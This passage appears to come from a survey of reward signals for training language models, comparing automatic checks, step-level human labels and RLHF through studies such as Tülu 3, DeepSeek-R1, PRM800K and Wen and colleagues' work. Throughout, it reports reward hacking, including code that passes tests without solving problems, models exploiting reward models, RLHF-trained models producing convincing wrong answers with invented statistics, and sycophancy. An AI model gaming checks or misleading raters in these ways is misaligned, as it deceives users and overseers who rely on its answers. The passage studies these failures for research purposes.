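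### How Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 divided the work

The training of Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 combined both kinds of reward. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models first on example answers, then on preference pairs with DPO, and finally with automatic checks. The checks covered GSM8K, MATH and instructions that a program can check were followed, but not code, which the team left for later work. In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, each kind of training mostly improved what its reward measured. The model scored 63.4% on MATH after training on example answers, 59.9% after DPO and 67.3% after training with checks. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness judged by a language model, rose from 30.4% to 49.8% with DPO and then only to 51.4% with checks.

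The team also tried to improve the model's mathematics and coding with preference pairs made for those subjects. Neither set raised its target scores, and both slightly lowered the average. Pairs for following precise instructions did help. To build them, the team had GPT-4o relax one requirement in a prompt and used the reply to the altered prompt as the rejected answer. That answer had a known fault, which may be why these pairs worked better.

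DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, almost entirely with automatic checks. It started with a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore had the pretrained model imitate a few thousand readable solutions before training it with checks. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 other examples, and trained the original pretrained model on all of them. The last stage combined checks with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

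| | R1-Zero | Readable examples | Then checks | Larger set of examples | R1: checks and learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad (CNMO) 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero had the highest score of all on the Chinese olympiad and by far the lowest on AlpacaEval, so checks alone can produce a model that is very accurate but unpleasant to use. The last stage improved the AlpacaEval score most. Some of that gain may reflect agreement between models, because one language model judges AlpacaEval and another labelled the training pairs. But people also liked R1, which in January 2025 shared first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking that uses votes between anonymous models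 and adjusts for style.

DeepSeek used the learned rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. When it trained for longer on the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern in summaries, but here Codeforces provided an independent measure of correctness. DeepSeek used no learned reward model to train R1-Zero on reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit one during large-scale training.

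Both projects got their preference labels mainly from language models. GPT-4o chose the better answers for Tülu 3, and DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, labelled the 66,000 pairs used for R1's helpfulness reward. People still supplied the answer keys, and DeepSeek had annotators verify the accuracy of some example outputs. In these two cases, then, automatic checks replaced models' imitation of human preference more than they replaced human raters.

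### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A check of the final answer gives full marks to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. That solution would mislead a student who reads it to learn the method, and the same reasoning may fail on the next problem. Pang and colleagues state that their method assumes a way to mark the final answer but not the reasoning.

Defenders of checks can reply that sound reasoning gets more answers right, so training will favour it on average. For example, a model might use a sound method that works 90% of the time in half its attempts, and a careless method that works 30% of the time in the other half. Three quarters of its correct answers then come from the sound method. If the model learns to imitate its correct answers and uses each method as often as it appears among them, the sound method's share rises from 50% to 75% after one round, 90% after two and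 96% after three. R1-Zero's training fits this argument, since words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning although the reward did not depend on them, but word counts are weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

The reply holds only if careless methods fail often enough. A guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, and a shortcut that works on every training problem never loses reward. The reply does not help with proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. Lee and colleagues' finding on step coherence also suggests that the steps contain useful information that checking only the answer misses.

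### Gaming the checker

Models can exploit automatic checks, just as they can exploit reward models. A program can pass software tests by returning the expected outputs for the known cases without solving the general problem. A reply can contain exactly the required number of words and still be useless. Even a model that does not exploit a check may neglect whatever the check leaves out, as R1-Zero did when it mixed languages. DeepSeek responded by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In an experiment on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

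Supporters of automatic checks usually reply that a rule is easier to repair than a reward model. A developer can read the program, see why it accepted a bad answer and add a test, while a reward model's faults lie in billions of parameters and may only show once training has exploited them. This is a fair point, but somebody has to notice the fault first. The reward can rise whether the model is improving or exploiting the checker, so developers still need separate tests and people to read some of the answers.

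### Gains from meaningless rewards

One objection to this view is that a large gain after training on automatic checks doesn't prove that the checks taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, varying only the reward. Rewarding answers that matched the correct label raised accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, by 29.1 percentage points from a start of 49.4%. Rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

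In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops pushing a token once its probability has moved too far from its old value. Random rewards would otherwise be expected to cancel out, because an answer is as likely to be pushed up as down. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token that starts at 10% gets no more upward push above 12% and no more downward push below 8%, so training tends to correct drift in either direction. For a token that starts at 90%, the limits are 72% and 108%. Its probability can never reach 108%, so training corrects only downward drift, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and says that this cannot replace a genuine reward.

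Qwen wrote Python code, without running it, in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code were right 28.0% of the time. If those two rates had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% would have raised accuracy by only about 8 points, and writing code every time would have raised it by less than 12. The increase in code therefore explains part of the 21-point gain, but something else must have improved too.

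Some of the remainder may come from memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to data contamination, meaning that the model had seen test questions in earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that meaningless rewards shift Qwen models towards memorised answers, and it looks for the network layers where this happens. The 2025 AIME questions were written after the models' training data ended. On that test, correct labels clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, as one would expect if memorisation were part of the explanation.

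Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler doubt about such studies. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few solved examples in its prompt, which requires no further training. Some of the reported gains may appear only because the original model's ability was underestimated.

Meaningless rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, and both OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct labels. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, GRPO with real checks raised a small Llama model from 13.1% to 28.4% on the three mathematics tests. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese olympiad is also hard to attribute to memorisation, since DeepSeek says that the competition took place after its pretraining data ended. DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same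 pretrained model with more conventional training, scored 43.2%. The gains that Qwen models made from meaningless rewards are therefore a good reason to distrust results from Qwen models alone, but they don't show that checks are useless. Whether real checks give a model new ability or only make its best answers more frequent is a separate question.

### Questions without a key

Most requests to a chat assistant have no single correct answer that a program could check against. Examples include requests for a letter to a landlord, a summary of a contract or advice about a worrying symptom. DeepSeek concedes that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that large-scale reinforcement learning on them remains an open problem.

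One reply is that skill gained on checkable problems carries over to other tasks. When DeepSeek trained the early version of R1 on automatic checks, its score rose from 74.1% to 83.8% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, and from 17.8% to 28.2% on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts. But its score fell from 77.0% to 73.2% on ArenaHard, where a language model judges open-ended replies. MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA also have answer keys, so the gains show that the skill carries over to other questions with definite answers. They are much weaker evidence that it carries over to tasks such as advising a patient, where a reply can be factually correct and still leave out what the patient most needed to know.

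Developers can also extend checks to questions that simple rules cannot mark. For some of R1's training examples, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether an answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. This covers many more questions, but someone must first write a good reference answer, and the judge is again a model that may make mistakes or respond to style. Where DeepSeek had no reliable signal, it had people annotate examples for the model to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

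## The view that experts should judge each step of the reasoning

Some researchers agree that a rater's preference between two answers is a poor guide to correctness, but they think the problem lies in what the rater is asked to judge. Neither a preference label nor a check of the final answer shows where a mistake is. These researchers think people help most with correctness when they read a solution line by line and mark the first mistake.

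On hard problems, knowing where a mistake is can be much more informative than knowing only that the solution is wrong. Suppose that 95% of a model's ten-step solutions are wrong. Because the outcome is so predictable, a label marking a solution right or wrong carries only 0.29 bits of information on average, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the first mistake is equally likely to fall on any of the ten steps, a label that identifies the step carries about 3.4 bits, or twelve times as much. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) make the same argument without the arithmetic in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A reward model trained on outcomes has to infer where each failed solution went wrong, while step labels supply that directly.

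### Two errors that cancel

Step labels can also catch mistakes that leave the final answer intact. The equation 9 − (x − 4) = 4 has the solution x = 9. Suppose a model solves it like this:

1. 9 − x − 4 = 4
2. 5 − x = 4
3. x = 5 + 4 = 9

Step 1 has a sign error, since removing the brackets should give 9 − x + 4. Step 2 follows from step 1. Step 3 adds 4 where it should subtract it, which happens to cancel the first error and give the correct answer. A program that compares final answers accepts the solution, but a person labelling the steps marks step 1 as wrong and need not read any further. If the right-hand side of the equation were 3, the same two mistakes would give x = 8 instead of 10.

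Models do sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give a particularly bad example about a man who uses six face masks a day. Asked how many he uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

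### From step labels to a choice among answers

A reward model trained on step labels, usually called a process reward model, takes the problem and the solution up to the end of a step as input and outputs the probability that the step is correct. The training penalty is again a negative logarithm, here of the probability the model assigned to the person's label.

To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the chance that the whole solution is free of mistakes. Multiplication slightly favours short solutions. Four steps scored 0.90 each give 0.66, while twelve steps scored 0.95 each give 0.54, even though each step of the longer solution has a higher score. Using the lowest step score instead would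 rank the longer solution first. The choice made little difference in their main experiment, where 78.2% of problems were solved using the product and 77.6% using the lowest score.

The developer then has a model attempt the same problem many times and returns the attempt with the highest score. The obvious alternative is a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Voting doesn't work when correct answers are rare. In Lightman and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 solved one trigonometry problem in 0.1% of its attempts, which would be about two in 1,860, and the reward model still picked a correct solution. The researchers chose that example to show the method at its best, so it doesn't indicate how often step scores identify a rare correct solution.

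### The comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K to compare feedback on outcomes with feedback on reasoning. To train on outcomes alone, they showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each problem. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle. To train on reasoning, they had the model imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K.

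They also collected step labels. Annotators saw a problem and its reference solution, and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. After discarding about a fifth of this data, mostly because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, the researchers had 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 steps. They used these to train a reward model, starting from one they had already trained on outcomes.

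For each main model, annotators then read 200 solutions that reached the right answer and looked for wrong steps. The last column below gives the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

| What the model learned from | How the answer was chosen from 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
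| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The kind of feedback made little difference to final answers but a large difference to the reasoning behind them, which testing only the final answers would not have revealed. With majority voting, about one in five correct answers came with faulty working when the model had learned from final answers alone, compared with about one in nine when it had learned from human solutions.

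These percentages are averages over two annotators who often disagreed. For the first model in the table, the figure is 7.9% if both had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. The second model did better on both measures, at 4.8% and 18.0%. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is far too small to mean anything. The annotators disagreed this much over the steps of grade-school arithmetic, which is a little worrying for the view that experts should judge each step.

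The outcome-trained reward model's performance is a bigger difficulty for the view. Its judgements agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a reward model can learn to recognise sound steps more easily than it can learn to work out the final answer internally. That would explain the last row of the table, where reasoning errors fell to 5.5% even though the model learned only from five worked examples, an answer key and a reward model trained on that key.

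The researchers warn against generalising from this. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so outcome labels indirectly provide a lot of information about the steps. In other fields, bad conduct may improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback elsewhere. But step feedback is limited by the annotator's understanding of the task. A program can measure a computer chip's power consumption and area, but someone judging each decision in its layout needs to know a lot about chip design, and may mark down a good decision because it is unfamiliar.

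Reward scores were also used to select questions to leave unanswered. When the model trained on human solutions answered every question, with the step-trained reward model choosing among its answers, the error rate was 14.1%. Leaving out the 30% of questions with the lowest scores reduced it to 2.7%.

### How OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (a version of GPT-4 not trained with RLHF), harder problems (from MATH) and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

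Contractors did the labelling, and the researchers thank the team at the data-labelling company Scale for its part in the work. Candidates first labelled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed further test questions into the work and removed people whose quality fell too far. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers from the threshold that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. This is closer to a worst case than an estimate, because 75% was the minimum for entry, though that minimum is low for people described as experts.

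The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant that the step was correct but made no progress. They could see the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. The researchers didn't show them a reference solution because they didn't want to limit the labellers to one method.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were wrong. This was slow, and many solutions made reasonable remarks without getting closer to an answer. For the rest of the data, GPT-4 wrote complete solutions and the labellers stopped judging at the first wrong step.

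The researchers chose these solutions over ten rounds. In each round, they ranked GPT-4's solutions with their latest reward model trained on step labels, and gave the labellers the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each, so the labels would correct a real error. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them uniformly at random.

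As a side effect of this choice, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer, so labelers had relatively few chances to catch errors that cancel out. Most of the labels locate mistakes in solutions that a final-answer check would have rejected anyway.

### Results on MATH

GPT-4 produced up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The step-trained reward model picked a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote, as Lightman reported in a talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023). The step-trained model's lead over the outcome-trained one was 29 problems, and this lead grew with the number of solutions per problem.

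The step-trained reward model's lead also held on more than 200 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 attempts at each. It chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the vote. In AP Calculus, the outcome-trained model did worse than the vote, at 68.9% against 80.0%, while the step-trained model reached 86.7%.

Differences in the training solutions confounded this comparison of labels. The outcome-trained reward model was trained on over ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the step-trained one was trained on solutions the researchers had picked to be difficult. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models. They had the large step-trained reward model label one set of solutions, since human labels would have cost too much, and trained three small reward models on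 that set. The first was trained on the step labels, the second only on whether the large model had accepted every step, and the third only on whether the final answer was right.

Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The second reward model also did noticeably better than the third, so part of the advantage came from no longer rewarding solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Lightman attributes the rest to the denser information in step labels, and thinks that much more outcome data might close that gap. The experiment may also explain why the two kinds of training gave similar final-answer results on GSM8K, where Uesato and colleagues had few step labels and many outcome labels. With those proportions, the two also performed about equally in this experiment.

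The researchers graded the chosen solutions by final answer alone, so the 78.2% doesn't show how many had sound reasoning. They also published some mistakes that their reward model failed to detect. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted one favourable outcome per colour, or five out of 30, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice moved, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The wrong step looks plausible, and a hurried person might also miss it.

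### Choosing an answer is not training a model

Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among GPT-4's attempts, not to train GPT-4, so the chance that a single attempt was correct did not change. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". A user who gets one attempt per question gains nothing from this kind of selection, and generating 1,860 attempts takes a lot of computation.

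Training is also a harder test of a reward model, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the scores. If the developer adds up the step scores, the model can score higher by padding a solution with true but pointless steps. Multiplying them instead can reward it for leaving steps out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more generally that a reward model trained on steps is still a learned judge, so it brings back the problems that automatic checks were meant to remove, being opaque and open to gaming.

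Uesato and colleagues trained a model using step scores. The model generated 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued, then learned from the finished solutions. After training, 12.9% of its final answers were wrong, and 3.8% of its correct answers had wrong reasoning behind them. When the same starting model was trained on whole-solution scores from an outcome-trained reward model, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%. Step labels gave no advantage here, though there were only 1,560 labelled solutions to learn from.

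In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained two small reward models on PRM800K, one to judge each step and one to judge whether a solution contained any wrong step. They used each to train a 1.3-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. The best version of the step reward raised accuracy on GSM8K by a third of its starting value but lowered it on MATH. The whole-solution reward raised accuracy on MATH by about 18% of its starting value but lowered it on GSM8K.

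The result depended heavily on how Pan and colleagues combined the step scores. Using the average or the lowest score made the model considerably worse. The best rule for GSM8K was to use the highest score, which rewards a solution for its best step however bad the others are. That is nearly the opposite of what the view implies, and it's hard to see why it should work.

This is weak evidence against step labels, however. The accuracies Pan and colleagues give in their text are only 0.5% to 2.6%. At 3% accuracy on the roughly 500 MATH questions they used, a relative gain of 18% would be about three more correct answers. They also gave the model the combined score only at the end of each solution, so the reward no longer showed where the mistake was, which was supposed to be the advantage of step labels.

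### Whether raters agree on specific errors

The view also assumes that people judge small pieces of an answer more reliably than whole answers. The best early evidence comes from outside mathematics. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark three kinds of error in paragraph-long answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, statements that the supplied Wikipedia passages did not support, and missing information. Separately, workers from the same group picked the better of two or more whole answers.

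Two workers agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. Some of this agreement is due to chance. About three quarters of the answers were incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on completeness about 63% of the time. But Wu and colleagues report higher agreement on each type of error than on overall preferences, and attribute this to the more concrete definitions.

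The reward models showed a similar difference. One trained to judge completeness correctly predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, while one trained on overall preferences predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, not much better than chance. The more specific feedback took workers about as long to give as the overall preferences, roughly six minutes per question.

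Training on the specific labels also produced fewer factual errors than training on preferences. When workers compared whole answers from the two trained models, they preferred the specific-label model's answer 30.5% of the time and the preference model's 24.5% of the time; the rest were ties. That is a lead of only 12 answers on 200 questions. The workers also had the relevant passages and a human-written answer to check against, which makes a factual error much easier to find than a gap in an unfamiliar proof.

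### Who has to supply the labels

In 2022 and 2023, neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues had a dependable way to label steps in mathematics without people, so the case for step labels was also a case for human judges. The two arguments are now separate, because there are other ways to produce step labels. Human step labels are expensive and so hard to collect on a large scale, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists two common substitutes, which are using a model as the judge and estimating a step's quality from how often a solution succeeds when a model continues it from that step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that the estimates from continuations agree poorly with human labels. The case for expert judges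 therefore depends less on whether it helps to know where a solution goes wrong than on whether people are needed to find the error.

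## The view that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Step labels help only if the person reading a solution can see the mistake. The most pessimistic view of human feedback is that training on people's approval makes mistakes harder to see. A model that is rewarded whenever a rater believes its answer can get more reward by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. People who hold this view expect approval to rise after training whether or not accuracy does, and they expect raters to miss more of the remaining errors.

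### Three rewards for one answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, build the argument on three rewards that the same answer could receive:

- True correctness is what the developer wants. Measuring it may take several experts with unlimited time, so it is usually too expensive to train on.
- Human approval is what a single rater decides in the time available.
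- The learned reward is a reward model's prediction of human approval, and ordinary RLHF trains on this one.

The argument then needs four premises:

1. Raters' mistakes follow a pattern. They accept wrong answers more often when the answers are assertive, long or agreeable.
2. The reward model picks up this pattern from the labels, so it scores some convincing wrong answers above correct ones.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason for the score.
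4. The features that raise the reward model's score also persuade people.

Nobody disputes that the RLHF objective trains a model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. It is less certain that those answers will also persuade people. A model can find answers that the reward model scores highly but any person would reject, as happened when Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarisation model too heavily. A developer who reads a few of those answers will notice the problem. But if wrong answers persuade people as well, the developer may read them and conclude that the model has improved.

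Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the reward model scores its confident wrong answer 0.5 points higher than the correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means that raters pick the wrong answer 62% of the time. With β at 0.25, the ideal solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the wrong answer's weight by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4. The wrong answer's weight rises from 0.4 to 2.96 while the correct answer's stays at 0.6, so the wrong answer's share rises from 40% to about 83%.

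Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Ideal training makes a given kind of answer more common exactly when the average of exp(reward / β) is higher over the starting model's answers of that kind than over all its other answers. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model's answers were split between the two groups. If the model in the example had started out right 99% of the time, the same reward gap would have raised its share of wrong answers from 1% to only 7%. The danger is therefore greatest on questions that are hard for the model, many of which are probably hard for raters too.

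Wrong answers can become more convincing even as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 30% are obviously faulty. The reward model gives the correct and the convincing wrong answers the same score and the faulty ones 1 point less, and β is again 0.25. Raters accept 70% of the convincing wrong answers and 20% of the faulty ones.

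| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 85% |
| Wrong but convincing answers | 10% | 14% |
| Obviously faulty answers | 30% | 1% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters accept | 33% | 67% |
| Share of all answers that are wrong and accepted | 13% | 10% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, has doubled. But the model is right far more often, and a reader is slightly less likely than before to see a wrong answer and believe it. Rewarding true correctness would have reduced convincing and obvious errors in the same proportion, leaving the rate at 33%. A rise in the false positive rate therefore suggests that the reward favours convincing errors over obvious ones, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse.

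### What Wen and colleagues did

Wen and colleagues tested the argument on reading and programming, using about 150 hours of work by human raters. The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset and were about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct choice and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic tasks with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests.

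The starting models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The researchers trained each to imitate example answers, then applied PPO with one of these rewards:

- For reading, a general reward model learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena.
- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

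The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a reward based on two tests in place of raters. In a pilot study, their raters had relied on writing simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The two-test reward correlated at 0.59 with the raters' judgements, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with those judgements.

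For the final evaluation, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers to the reading questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so the raters could only skim it or search for the relevant part. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. All the raters earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

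| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. After training on the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

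Raters spent slightly longer on the later model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so laziness does not explain the result. The share of raters who individually got worse ranged from 71% in one reading experiment to 90% in programming, so the result does not come from a few gullible people. The researchers also calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which rules out the explanation that the later model failed on harder questions.

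When the reading model was wrong before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently for its choice and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. Programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters could not follow them and relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The wrong program that the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

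In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct. The models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less, which supports the claim that the flawed rewards caused the problem. But on the reading questions, the explanations were often so unconvincing that raters marked themselves unsure, and approval rose only slightly or fell. A correct answer with a poor explanation is of limited use to someone who has to decide whether to trust it.

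No person's approval entered the training in the programming experiment. The model trained on an automatic check that was too easy, learned to pass it, and turned out to fool people who checked programs in much the same way. That is good evidence that a weak test can produce convincing errors. It is therefore as much a warning to supporters of automatic checks as to supporters of human feedback. (What programmers' own ratings add to proper tests is a separate matter.)

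### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, originally wanted to build on this work. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward and again saw the learned reward rise while accuracy slipped. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which led them to examine the code.

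The code gave the reward model the question, the two choices and the argument written by the model in training, but not the story. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened stories contained enough information to settle the questions, and it rated about 88% of them as insufficient. Because the model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model had no story to check answers against, sounding plausible was almost the only way to get a higher reward.

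They then gave the full stories to both models, which required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that could take in longer texts. They also had the answering model reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original had chosen first and argued afterwards. The reward model's new prompt marked which quotations came from the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

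When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy. The newer model or the new prompts must explain why accuracy stopped falling, but the researchers did not separate their effects.

They did not repeat the human study. After their changes the model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has measured whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. The example with three kinds of answer shows that this could happen even as accuracy rises. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, although its reward model had no access to the story either.

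They also did not rerun the programming experiment. They found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, so that result remains more credible than the reading one.

Chandna and colleagues still consider it clearly true in theory that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in real products that learned from users' ratings. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard training on paid raters' judgements.

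The original researchers replied in a section of the reanalysis that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to see what flawed supervision does. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They had withheld the story to imitate real raters, who cannot check a long article in a few minutes. They added that popular training software commonly cuts texts short and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They stand by their conclusion but accept that people may disagree about where unintended deception begins.

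Their point about raters is reasonable, because some cannot check the answers they judge, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier studies behind this design had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They object that the paper never mentions the missing story, though a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. The reading experiment shows that a model learns to sound right when neither it nor its judge can find out what is right. It provides little evidence about training in which the reward has some connection to the truth.

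### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. The argument covers sycophancy as a special case, in which a response wins approval by agreeing with the user.

The best-known early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

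To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs for 23 features, then tested which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

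Training can still greatly amplify a small preference like this. But it amplifies the preference for truthfulness in the same way, so the outcome depends on which has the larger effect on a given question. Consistent with this, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when the researchers selected answers or trained a model more strongly for high scores from the reward model behind Claude 2.

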